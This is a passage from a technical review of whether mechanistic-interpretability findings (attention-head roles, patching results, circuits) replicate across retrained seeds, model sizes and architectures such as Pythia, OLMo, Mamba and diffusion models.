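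Matching heads by attention can also mistake a general pattern for a specialised role. In Rivière and Trott's main sentences, the clarifying word always came immediately before the noun. When they inserted a phrase such as "sort of" between the two words, one of the two heads they had identified in the original model attended mostly to the inserted phrase. Some of the heads in the retrained models may likewise attend to the previous word, whatever it is. Trott found heads that do this in the same nine models, also in layer 3 or 4.

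A researcher can instead match heads by causal effect, patching every head in both models on the same prompts and pairing heads whose effects correlate across prompts. The best match among 144 candidates will look good partly by luck, so the researcher should choose the pairs on one set of prompts and measure their agreement on another. Self-repair also complicates the comparison, because it makes name movers such as head 9.9 look less important under noising than under denoising. In a retrained model without backup heads, a head that writes the same information could have a much larger noising effect, so the researcher should compare heads under both noising and denoising.

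The third way is to define a role in advance and search each model for components that fit it. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) did this for the IOI task in Pythia models of several sizes. Every model's circuit had name movers and heads that steer attention away from the repeated name, but the circuit in the 160-million-parameter model had no duplicate-token heads. Matching by role can therefore show which parts of a circuit recur across models.

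### Attention patterns in 1,210 models

In the largest study of this kind, *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) matched heads by attention. They trained GPT-like models in 26 configurations. Twenty-four of these covered every combination of 2, 4 or 8 layers, 8 or 16 heads per layer, MLPs or no MLPs, and two training algorithms. They trained each of the 24 50 times on 2 billion tokens of web text. The other two were GPT-2 small with each algorithm, trained five times each on 9 billion tokens.

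For each head $i$ in a reference model $m$, they searched the same layer of every other model $n$ for the most similar head $j$:

$$S_i = \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{n \neq m} \max_j\ \overline{\cos}\big(A_i^{(m)}, A_j^{(n)}\big)$$

Here $N$ is the number of models, $A$ is a head's table of attention weights for a prompt, and $\overline{\cos}$ is the cosine similarity of two such tables, averaged over 100 prompts. A head has a stability of 1 if every other model has a head with identical attention weights on these prompts.

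In an 8-layer model with 8 heads per layer, average stability was about 1.0 in layer 1 and fell to about 0.70 in layer 5. The gap between the most and least stable layers was wider in deeper models, and in the 8- and 12-layer models the least stable layer was near the middle. Allowing matches from other layers raised the scores only slightly. Most heads still had their best match in the same layer, though middle-layer heads more often matched heads in neighbouring layers.

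The choice of training algorithm made a substantial difference. Adam is a common method for adjusting weights, and AdamW is a version that also shrinks every weight slightly at each step. AdamW clearly raised stability in the 8- and 12-layer models and in all models without MLPs, and it barely changed how well the models predicted text. Bali and colleagues suspect that large weights cause instability, since layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable. This correlation was negative in all 18 configurations with four or more layers, ranging from −0.03 to −0.96. (The perfect correlations they report for two-layer models mean nothing, because two points always lie on a line.)

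The residual stream, compared using centred kernel alignment (CKA), was more stable than the heads that write to it. CKA measures whether prompts with similar representations in one model also have similar representations in the other. CKA and the head score have different scales, so the size of the gap is hard to interpret. CKA also ignores rotations. If a second model stored the same information in a rotated residual stream, CKA could be 1, but a direction DAS had learned in the first model would be useless in the second.

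### What similar attention does and doesn't imply

Bali and colleagues measured the similarity of attention patterns, which is different from agreement between patching effects. Suppose a layer in one model has two heads, one attending only to the first of two words and the other only to the second. In the corresponding layer of another model, both heads divide their attention equally between the two words. Each head's attention pattern then has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with its best match in the other model. Yet if all four heads transform what they copy in the same way, the two layers produce identical outputs.

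The score for dissimilar heads also depends on prompt length. A head that attends only to the current token and one that spreads its attention evenly over all tokens so far have a cosine similarity of 0.68 on a 5-token prompt and 0.30 on a 50-token prompt. The study found that stability falls sharply as prompts get longer, and this dependence may account for part of the fall. Heads within an early or late layer also resembled one another more than heads within a middle layer did. If all the heads in a layer look alike, each will have a good match in any retrained model.

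In one experiment, the researchers did intervene on a reference model. They set each head's output to zero, recorded how much worse the model predicted text, and correlated this damage with the head's stability within each layer. The correlation became more negative in deeper layers, so they conclude that unstable heads matter more there. This conclusion is tentative, because they describe the correlations as small and noisy, and with eight heads in a layer, a correlation has to exceed about 0.71 in size to be statistically significant. The test also used a single model per configuration and doesn't show whether matched heads have matching effects.

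A patching result from a middle layer is thus a good candidate for replication, but neither a low nor a high stability score establishes whether the replication would succeed. Bali and colleagues have released the weights of all their models, so other researchers could test this by patching the matched heads.

### Other families of retrained models

Researchers can also repeat the analysis on the Pythia models. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) released nine new training runs for each of five model sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. With the originals, that makes 50 runs, each with 154 saved checkpoints. The paper also lists earlier collections: 25 versions of BERT, a model that fills in missing words; 10 GPT-2 runs in two sizes; and 10 runs of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, whose checkpoints are not public.

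Each new Pythia seed changed both the initial weights and the way documents were packed into training batches, so a difference between runs can't be attributed to either change alone. Rivière and Trott incorrectly describe the runs as having seen identical batches.

Runs of the same size reached similar accuracy, except for two of the ten 410M runs, whose training was unstable. The runs agreed less on individual questions. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical answers, and it settled at about 0.5. On a four-option test with evenly spread answers, a kappa of 0.5 means two models give the same answer about 62% of the time. Equal accuracy is therefore weak evidence that two models behave alike, and even weaker evidence that they share a mechanism.

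### Interventions repeated on retrained models

Few studies repeat the intervention itself. *Start Making Sense(s)* measured attention in all nine retrained models but disabled heads only in the original ones. The three-seed VAE studies did repeat their interventions, but they compared averages over whole models, so they did not match individual components across seeds.

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) is a better example. The researchers trained a small transformer from five sets of initial weights. For each of the eight heads in the second layer, they disabled the other seven and measured how well the model did its task. Across all 40 heads, the ones with stronger induction behaviour gave higher accuracy and lower loss. They didn't need to pair heads between models because their claim was about how a head's behaviour relates to its effect.

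Replication is even easier when the network's design fixes what each part does. In *THEIA*, Li (2026) trained a small network for three-valued logic, in which a statement can be true, false or unknown, with separate modules for arithmetic, order, sets and logic. In five models trained from different seeds, Li replaced the order module's output in a problem whose answer was "true" with its output from a matched problem whose answer was "unknown". The answer changed to "unknown" in all 4,898 "or" problems and all 4,719 "and" problems.

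That perfect record is less informative than it looks, because any model that answered the second problem correctly had to change its answer under the patch. The logic module receives only the order module's output, the set module's output and the operator. The last two were identical in each pair, so the patch gave the logic module exactly the inputs of the second problem.

Some retrained models behave the same way but use different mechanisms. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes two models that developed qualitatively different circuits for modular addition (the kind used on a clock face) from different initial weights. It also reports that only 1% to 5% of neurons had counterparts across GPT-2 models trained from different initial weights, although the comparison may have missed some matches because some neurons respond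 to several unrelated things.

### Seeds that leave the model unchanged

Several recent papers report stability across seeds without retraining a model from scratch. Punzo and colleagues used three seeds only to repeat the circuit search with different examples, although they call the test a comparison with "random initializations". *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) searched for circuits with five seeds in each of two protein models, ESM-3 and ESM-C. In ESM-3, 83% of the attention heads that appeared in any circuit (149 of 180) appeared in at least four of the five, compared with 36% of the neurons.

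*Circuit Condensation* (2026) continues training an existing model to concentrate a behaviour in fewer connections. Across three seeds, the typical Jaccard index between circuits ranged from 0.53 for IOI to 0.83 for induction, at least 45 times the value expected by chance. But this training starts from a model whose heads already have their roles, so the overlap is weak evidence that circuits would match across models trained from scratch.

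Studdiford and Misra used 50 seeds. Of the other studies in the table below, only Bali and colleagues used as many, with up to 50. Studdiford and Misra's seeds changed only the starting values of two invented words, which they added to a model whose other weights stayed frozen. Interventions they had developed on real nouns also worked on the invented ones, which shows that the mechanism extends to new words in the same model.

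| Study | Seeds | What differed between seeds | Causal test on models trained from scratch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bali and colleagues | 5 or 50 | The whole training run | No, attention compared (heads disabled in one model per configuration) |
| Rivière and Trott | 9 | Initial weights and training batches | No, attention compared |
| *What needs to go right for an induction head?* | 5 | Initial weights | Yes |
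| Li | 5 | The whole training run | Yes |
| *Circuit Condensation* | 3 | Post-training of an existing model | No |
| Studdiford and Misra | 50 | Starting values of two new words | No |
| *Induction Meets Biology* | 5 | The circuit search | No |
| Punzo and colleagues | 3 | The circuit search and its examples | No |

### Three levels of replication

How much has to recur in a retrained model depends on the claim.

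| Level | What recurs | Example of a claim that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Same component | The same effect at the same location | A monitor built for head 9.9 will work on a retrained model without a new search |
| Same role, different component | A component somewhere with the same function and effect | Training this architecture on these data produces name movers |
| Same behaviour only | The output, possibly by another mechanism | Models trained this way can do the IOI task |

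Same-component replication is unlikely for individual heads, because their order is arbitrary, but it is reasonable to expect for a module with a fixed job, as in THEIA. Most general claims about circuits need the middle level, which requires both a match and a causal test on each retrained model. A claim about one released model needs no retraining. For a company monitoring a particular model, it matters little whether another training run would have produced the same circuit, but the company has to check again when it replaces the model.

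The number of seeds limits how general a claim can be. For a role that appears in every model a researcher trains, the table gives the 95% lower confidence bound on the share of all such training runs that would produce it.

| Models trained, all with the role | Lowest plausible share of runs |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 50 | 94% |

Testing three to five seeds can therefore show that a circuit isn't unique to one run, but it can't show that nearly all runs have it. It can also miss unusual runs. A researcher who picked three of the ten 410M Pythia runs at random would have a 47% chance of missing both unstable ones.

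## Comparing results across architectures

Two models with different architectures also come from different training runs, so a comparison between them includes everything that varies between seeds. Changing the architecture, unlike retraining, also means that the parts of the two networks may not correspond and that the same patch may remove different information from each.

### What to align first

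| What to align | What goes wrong otherwise | A workable rule |
|---|---|---|
| Component | Some architectures have no attention heads | Compare parts that move the same information, such as the residual stream |
| Depth | Layer 6 is halfway through one model and a quarter of the way through another | Divide the layer number by the number of layers |
| Counterfactual | A name may be one token in one model and two in another | Use only words that are single tokens in every model |
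| Output score | Logits have no common unit | Report effects as a share of the gap between the clean and counterfactual runs |
| Baseline performance | A model that often fails has less to lose | Report unpatched scores, and compare examples that both models solve |

Normalised effects are easier to compare than raw ones. Suppose model B is identical to model A except that every entry in its final matrix is doubled. Every logit difference and raw patching effect is then twice as large in B as in A. The recovery scores and the ranking of components stay the same because the factor of two cancels in the scores and doesn't affect the order.

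*Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) compares Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, three language models that each use about a billion parameters per token. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model with 64 alternative sets of MLP weights in each layer, and it uses eight of them for any one token. In one task, a prompt states where two people live and then asks about one of them. Disabling the heads that attend to the previous token lowered accuracy by 32.0 percentage points in OLMo and 37.6 in OLMoE. But OLMo started at 79.0% and OLMoE at 91.0%, so both lost about 41% of their original accuracy. Xu concludes that no two of the study's twelve combinations of task and model share the same main circuit at a comparable effect size, but OLMo and OLMoE come close to being a counterexample on this task.

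Normalising can't correct for the difference when a single head performs a role in one model and four heads share it in another. Each of the four would have a small effect and a low rank, although together they perform the same role, so comparisons need to include groups of heads as well as individual ones.

### Circuits across model sizes

The simplest comparison keeps the design fixed and changes only the size. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* tracked circuits in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters over 300 billion tokens of training. Individual heads changed roles during training. In the 160-million-parameter model, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and stopped being one after about 30 billion. Late in training, head 11.0 took over from head 5.9 in promoting the next item of a sequence.

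The researchers used path patching on the IOI task to find out whether the algorithm had changed too. They divided the effect of disabling the expected heads by the effect of disabling every component that could influence the same receiver. In models with at least 160 million parameters, this ratio was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that act directly on the output. It stayed stable even as individual heads joined or left the circuit. Circuit size also tended to increase with model size, with correlations of 0.6 to 0.9 depending on the task.

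These results come from one model family trained on one dataset, and they differ from results in GPT-2. GPT-2's negative name movers lower the right name's logit, whereas similar heads in Pythia mostly lower the wrong name's logit, which helps the model predict the right name.

This kind of difference can arise even between models with the same architecture. *The Same But Different* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-2 small with CPM-distilled, a Chinese model of identical architecture and size. Path patching found largely the same IOI circuit in both, but CPM had no negative name movers, and it had a head that suppresses the repeated name, as Pythia does. The two models also differed in ability, with CPM preferring the right name in 84.5% of cases and GPT-2 in 99.5%.

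### Circuits across model families

Xu selected heads in each model by their attention patterns, replaced their outputs with averages, and recorded how often the model's top choice was still correct. The table gives the results for IOI, with changes in percentage points.

| Heads disabled | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
| Previous-token heads | −82 | +6 | +26 |
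| Five strongest name movers | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| Five heads that attend most to the repeated name | −33 | −32 | +1 |

The models appear to depend on different kinds of heads partly because of the score used. OLMoE's accuracy is low because words other than the two names often rank first, yet it ranks the right name above the wrong one in 99.6% of prompts. Disabling the heads that attend to the repeated name cut its logit difference by 76%, from 3.95 to 0.95. These heads therefore matter in OLMoE too, but accuracy doesn't reflect their effect.

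The result for Pythia's previous-token heads is harder to dismiss as general damage to the model. Disabling these heads left accuracy on the greater-than task unchanged and lowered accuracy on the task about where people live by only 5.8 points. This may be a real difference in mechanism, but the evidence comes from one training run per model.

Xu also proposes that mixture-of-experts models build many skills on previous-token heads, because these heads had the largest effect in OLMoE on three of four tasks. The evidence is thin. On the greater-than task, disabling them lowered accuracy by 6.0 points, against 4.6 for the task-specific heads, but the order reverses when the effect is measured by logit difference (2.21 against 2.33). The study includes only one mixture-of-experts model, and OLMo, which has no experts, also relied most on previous-token heads in one task.

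Xu's baseline for GPT-2 small needs checking. Xu reports that the model prefers the right name in only 57% of IOI prompts, whereas other researchers found about 99% using very similar sentences. The gap is more likely to come from an error in running GPT-2 than from a real failure of the model. Testing a familiar model with a known score is an easy way to catch such problems before interpreting any patching results.

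### Mamba and other state-space models

Mamba is a language model without attention heads. Each layer mixes the current token with the three before it, using a fixed weighted sum called a short convolution. It then uses the result to update a running state, which carries information to later tokens. Models that rely on such a state are called state-space models.

Mamba has a residual stream, so some transformer experiments can be repeated on it directly. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) patches the vector after each layer, as Meng and colleagues did in GPT. Blocking attention between two tokens is harder to reproduce because Mamba has no attention weights to set to zero.

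Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, show how a patch that works in one architecture can mislead in another. They trained small models on lists of pairs such as "A 2 C 3 F 9", each followed by a query such as "C", whose answer is "3". They changed the matching key in the list, then restored the second layer's clean input at one position at a time. The table shows the probability of the right answer in the largest models.

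| Model | Unaltered | Key altered | Restored at the key | Restored at the value | Restored at the query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100.0% | 4.8% | 5.3% | 100.0% | 4.3% |
| Mamba | 90.3% | 4.9% | 5.3% | 5.4% | 90.3% |

The transformer uses two-layer induction, storing the key at the value's position before retrieving the value. Mamba seems to skip the storage step, because the answer has already reached the query by the end of the first layer.

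Arora and colleagues patched inside the layer by restoring only the short convolution's output in ten Mamba models that had learned the task to some extent. In nine, the first layer's convolution moved information about the key to the token just after the value. In the tenth, the second layer's convolution moved it to the value itself. Mamba therefore also links the key and value before retrieval, but it usually does both within one layer, so a patch between layers comes too late to detect the intermediate step.

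*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge et al., 2024) found the same one-token delay in Mamba-130M, a model trained on ordinary text. Path patching traced the model's induction behaviour mainly to the running state of layer 17 of 24. Information about a pair of tokens entered that state one position after the pair. Since two such different experiments agree, the delay is probably typical of Mamba. A researcher who patched only the value's position would miss it.

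Architecture doesn't fully determine the mechanism, however. Arora and colleagues also designed a task in which a key and its value need not be adjacent. Mamba learned this task even without its short convolution, which it had needed for the original task, and it then stored the association at the value, as a transformer does.

Wang and colleagues also provide the best example of a baseline for comparing architectures. They trained sparse autoencoders on Mamba-130M and Pythia-160M, which share a tokenizer and training data, and matched each Pythia feature to the Mamba feature most correlated with it.

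| Compared with Pythia-160M | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| The same model, with retrained autoencoders | 0.81 |
| Pythia-160M trained from another seed | 0.76 |
| Mamba-130M | 0.74 |

The other two rows put most of the gap between 0.74 and 1 in context, since it also appears between two Pythia models, or even between two analyses of the same model. The 0.74 is therefore little evidence of a substantial architectural difference. Matching features tended to lie at the same relative depth, with layer $l$ of Pythia's 12 corresponding to about layer $2l$ of Mamba's 24. But the closest matches were mostly simple features that respond to individual tokens, and a correlation doesn't show that two features have the same effect on the output.

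*Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports sufficiency scores of 0.42 to 0.58 for circuits in Mamba and infers that Mamba's computation is distributed. It doesn't report a transformer's score on the same test, so we can't tell whether this distinguishes Mamba from a transformer.

### Language models converted to masked diffusion

Masked diffusion language models fill in blanks and can use the text on both sides of each blank. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Kong, Lee and Jo, 2026) studies two that were made by further training ordinary next-token models. Dream comes from Qwen2.5-7B and DiffuLLaMA from LLaMA-2-7B. Because each diffusion model started from the weights of its next-token model, every attention head has a natural counterpart at the same index in the other model.

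The study used four tasks. IOI and greater-than depend mainly on earlier text. Countdown asks for an arithmetic expression that reaches a target number, and infilling asks for a phrase missing between two passages. To classify the tasks, Kong and colleagues measured how much the later text reduces uncertainty about a token $x_t$:

$$\Delta H = H(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - H(x_t \mid x_{\setminus t})$$

The first term is the uncertainty given only the earlier tokens, and the second is the uncertainty given all the other tokens. The difference was positive for Countdown and infilling but not for IOI or greater-than.

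For each model and task, they ran EAP-IG on 500 examples that both models in a pair solved and selected the 1,000 connections with the largest estimated effects. They then measured how much the two models' sets overlapped and the average layer of each set, weighted by estimated effect. The number of shared connections below is calculated from the Jaccard index.

| Task | Pair | Jaccard index | Shared connections | Average layer, original → converted |
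|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Qwen/Dream | 0.193 | 324 | 17.5 → 20.4 |
| IOI | LLaMA/DiffuLLaMA | 0.088 | 162 | 18.2 → 19.8 |
| Greater-than | Qwen/Dream | 0.290 | 450 | 18.7 → 14.4 |
| Greater-than | LLaMA/DiffuLLaMA | 0.054 | 102 | 17.3 → 11.7 |
| Countdown | Qwen/Dream | 0.008 | 16 | 16.5 → 4.8 |
| Countdown | LLaMA/DiffuLLaMA | 0.032 | 62 | 17.1 → 5.3 |
| Infilling | Qwen/Dream | 0.225 | 367 | 13.7 → 3.8 |
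| Infilling | LLaMA/DiffuLLaMA | 0.018 | 35 | 13.1 → 3.9 |

The change in depth varies with the type of task. The circuits for Countdown and infilling moved 9 to 12 layers earlier in both pairs, those for greater-than moved 4 to 6 layers earlier, and those for IOI moved slightly later. Overlap separates the tasks less clearly, since Qwen and Dream share more connections for infilling than for IOI. The evidence that conversion preserves circuits for some tasks and reorganises them for others is therefore stronger for depth than for individual connections.

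Interpreting low overlap also requires an estimate of the highest overlap to expect. Méloux and colleagues found that circuits from resampled data in a single Llama model overlapped by only 0.33 to 0.42 on IOI and greater-than. By that standard, the 0.290 overlap for greater-than is high.

Ablation supports part of the account. On IOI in the Qwen/Dream pair, disabling the shared connections reduced accuracy to 28.1%, while disabling an equal number of random unshared ones left it at 92.4%. The shared connections clearly matter, but they may have had larger estimated effects to begin with, so unshared connections with equally large estimates would be a fairer control. For Countdown, disabling the early-layer structures in the converted models did more damage than disabling random or late-layer ones, so the shift in depth isn't just an error in the gradient estimates.

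The Countdown result applies only to the 20.3% of problems that both models solved. Qwen solved 23.6% overall and Dream solved 47.7%. The study also does not isolate the cause, as Kong and colleagues acknowledge, because the training objective, the data and the generation method all changed together. Training the original model further on the same data with next-token prediction would separate the effect of the data from the effects of the other two changes.

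### How patching works in an image diffusion model

An image diffusion model runs the same layers at every denoising step, so a patch at one step also changes the input to later steps. Patching a layer at every step measures a joint effect, which may not equal the sum of the effects of patching each step alone.

The prompt enters through attention. In cross-attention, the image supplies the queries and the text supplies the keys and values:

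$$Q = hW^Q,\quad K = eW^K,\quad V = eW^V,\quad \text{output} = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Here $h$ represents the image, $e$ represents the text, the $W$ matrices are learned weights, and $d$ is the length of a query. In Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), every cross-attention layer receives the same $e$. A researcher can therefore change the prompt for one layer without changing it for the others.

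Newer models such as Stable Diffusion 3 (SD3) and FLUX use joint attention, in which image and text attend to each other and every layer updates both. Later layers don't receive the original text embedding, so there is no fixed $e$ to swap. The researcher has to run the second prompt through the whole model, save the text keys and values at the chosen layer, and insert them into the run on the first prompt.

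This change affected which methods could locate knowledge. *Precise Parameter Localization for Textual Generation in Diffusion Models* (Staniszewski, Cywiński and colleagues, 2025) reviews the earlier work. In 2023, Basu and colleagues used causal tracing to look for styles, objects and facts in Stable Diffusion. In 2024, they extended the search to SDXL and DeepFloyd IF by changing the text that individual cross-attention layers receive. They found that only certain layers controlled a given style or object. That method doesn't work in SD3 or FLUX because it relies on a fixed text input.

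### Where image models handle written words

Staniszewski and colleagues looked for the layers that determine which word appears on an object in the image, such as a sign. They patched each layer with text keys and values from a prompt containing a different word. They then read the image with character-recognition software and scored how well the characters matched each word, from 0 to 1. They found three such layers out of 70 in SDXL, one of 22 in DeepFloyd IF and one of 24 in SD3. In each model, these layers contain less than 1% of the parameters.

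The models differ in how well they write, so their raw scores are not directly comparable. The last column below shows the result of applying the recovery formula to the published scores, with the unpatched model's score on its own word counted as full success.

| Model | Own word, unpatched | New word, unpatched | New word, patched | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | 0.354 | 0.206 | 0.324 | 0.80 |
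| DeepFloyd IF | 0.554 | 0.244 | 0.475 | 0.75 |
| SD3 | 0.544 | 0.231 | 0.333 | 0.33 |

SDXL and SD3 have almost the same patched score, but SD3 renders text much more accurately, so patching its single layer produces only a third of the possible change. The claim that one layer determines the word is better supported for DeepFloyd IF than for SD3. This share may also depend on the prompt, since patching the same SD3 layer gave a raw score of 0.68 on simple prompts about signs.

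The layers are few and specialised. When the inserted prompt described both a different word and a different scene, the word tended to change while the scene stayed close to the original.

Patching these layers worked better as an editing method in some models than in others. On simple prompts, it scored 0.34 for the new word in SDXL and 0.70 in DeepFloyd IF, compared with 0.29 and 0.27 for prompt-to-prompt, an established method. In SD3, patching scored 0.68, while a version of prompt-to-prompt that the researchers had adapted for joint attention scored 0.90. But the adapted version changed the rest of the picture more, with a structural similarity to the original of 0.58 compared with 0.74 for patching, and took 118 seconds per image instead of 15.

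### Other knowledge in diffusion transformers

In *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025) studied three newer models (PixArt-α, FLUX and SANA). They ranked each model's blocks (groups of layers) by how much the words for a concept contributed to the image through attention. To test the ranking, they replaced the text in the top-ranked blocks with a neutral version, such as "a character" for "the Batman", and used a vision-language model to check whether the concept still appeared.

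The highest-ranked blocks were concentrated in a narrow part of SANA and more spread out in PixArt-α. Results also varied by concept. In PixArt-α, feeding neutral text to four blocks removed the recognisable style of about 80% of artists, but removing Van Gogh's took about twelve blocks. In FLUX, the same treatment suppressed famous characters, places and people more than it suppressed animals.

The intervention differs slightly across the three models. In PixArt-α, the neutral text reaches only the chosen blocks. In FLUX, the intervention overwrites the text stream entering a block, and that block passes its updated text on to the next one. Unless the software then restores the original text, later blocks also lose part of the concept, which could make knowledge in FLUX look more concentrated than it is. Replacing only the text keys and values, as Staniszewski and colleagues do, would avoid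 most of this problem.

In *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026) trained a language model to answer questions about the activations of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. They used gradients from its answers to rank 1,375 components by their influence on attributes such as colour or drawing style. They then generated pairs of images from the same noise and swapped the top components' outputs between the two images at every step. Swapping four components changed the attribute in 56% of cases and swapping 32 changed it in 86%, compared with 8% and 13% for random components.

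The ranking also changed during generation. Attention to the prompt contributed less at later steps, while early MLPs contributed more. But Yamamoto and colleagues trained a separate question-answering model for each step they analysed, so some of the change could come from those models. They did not repeat the training with other seeds or test other image generators.

Butt, Skierś and colleagues (2026) tested transfer between models in *Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. They fitted curved paths through the activations of FLUX.1-schnell for gradual changes such as ageing, using a single denoising step. The same paths also worked with four steps and in FLUX.1-dev, and gave better results than a straight direction in all three settings. The two models share an architecture, so the result shows transfer between closely related models but leaves open whether a similar result would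 hold in SANA.

### Explaining a disagreement

When two architectures give different results, the mechanism may differ, the intervention may mean something different in each, or the measure may be on a different scale. Scale is the easiest to check, because it usually requires only rescoring the same runs. If the disagreement shrinks when effects are expressed as shares of each model's own gap, or when logit difference replaces accuracy, the mechanism may be the same in both. OLMoE's heads that attend to the repeated name are an example.

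To check the intervention, researchers can patch a place that all the relevant information must pass through, where recovery should be nearly complete in both models. They can then patch smaller parts of each layer to see whether the same intermediate step appears, as it did in Mamba's convolution. Some interventions suit only certain architectures. Researchers learn nothing from replacing a whole layer in a sequential encoder, and little from sweeping single latent values in a VQ-VAE. If the study used gradient estimates, researchers should first test exact patches on a sample, because those estimates performed so differently in two robot-control models.

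A remaining difference may lie in the mechanism, but it could still come from the training run. Testing this requires several seeds of each architecture, and results should differ more between architectures than between seeds of the same architecture. Researchers also need an experiment that would give different results under the two proposed mechanisms. If Pythia 1B relies on previous-token heads for IOI and OLMo 1B does not, disabling previous-token heads should impair IOI performance in retrained copies of Pythia 1B but not in retrained copies of OLMo 1B. The PolyPythias collection can't be used for this test because its retrained models stop at 410 million parameters.
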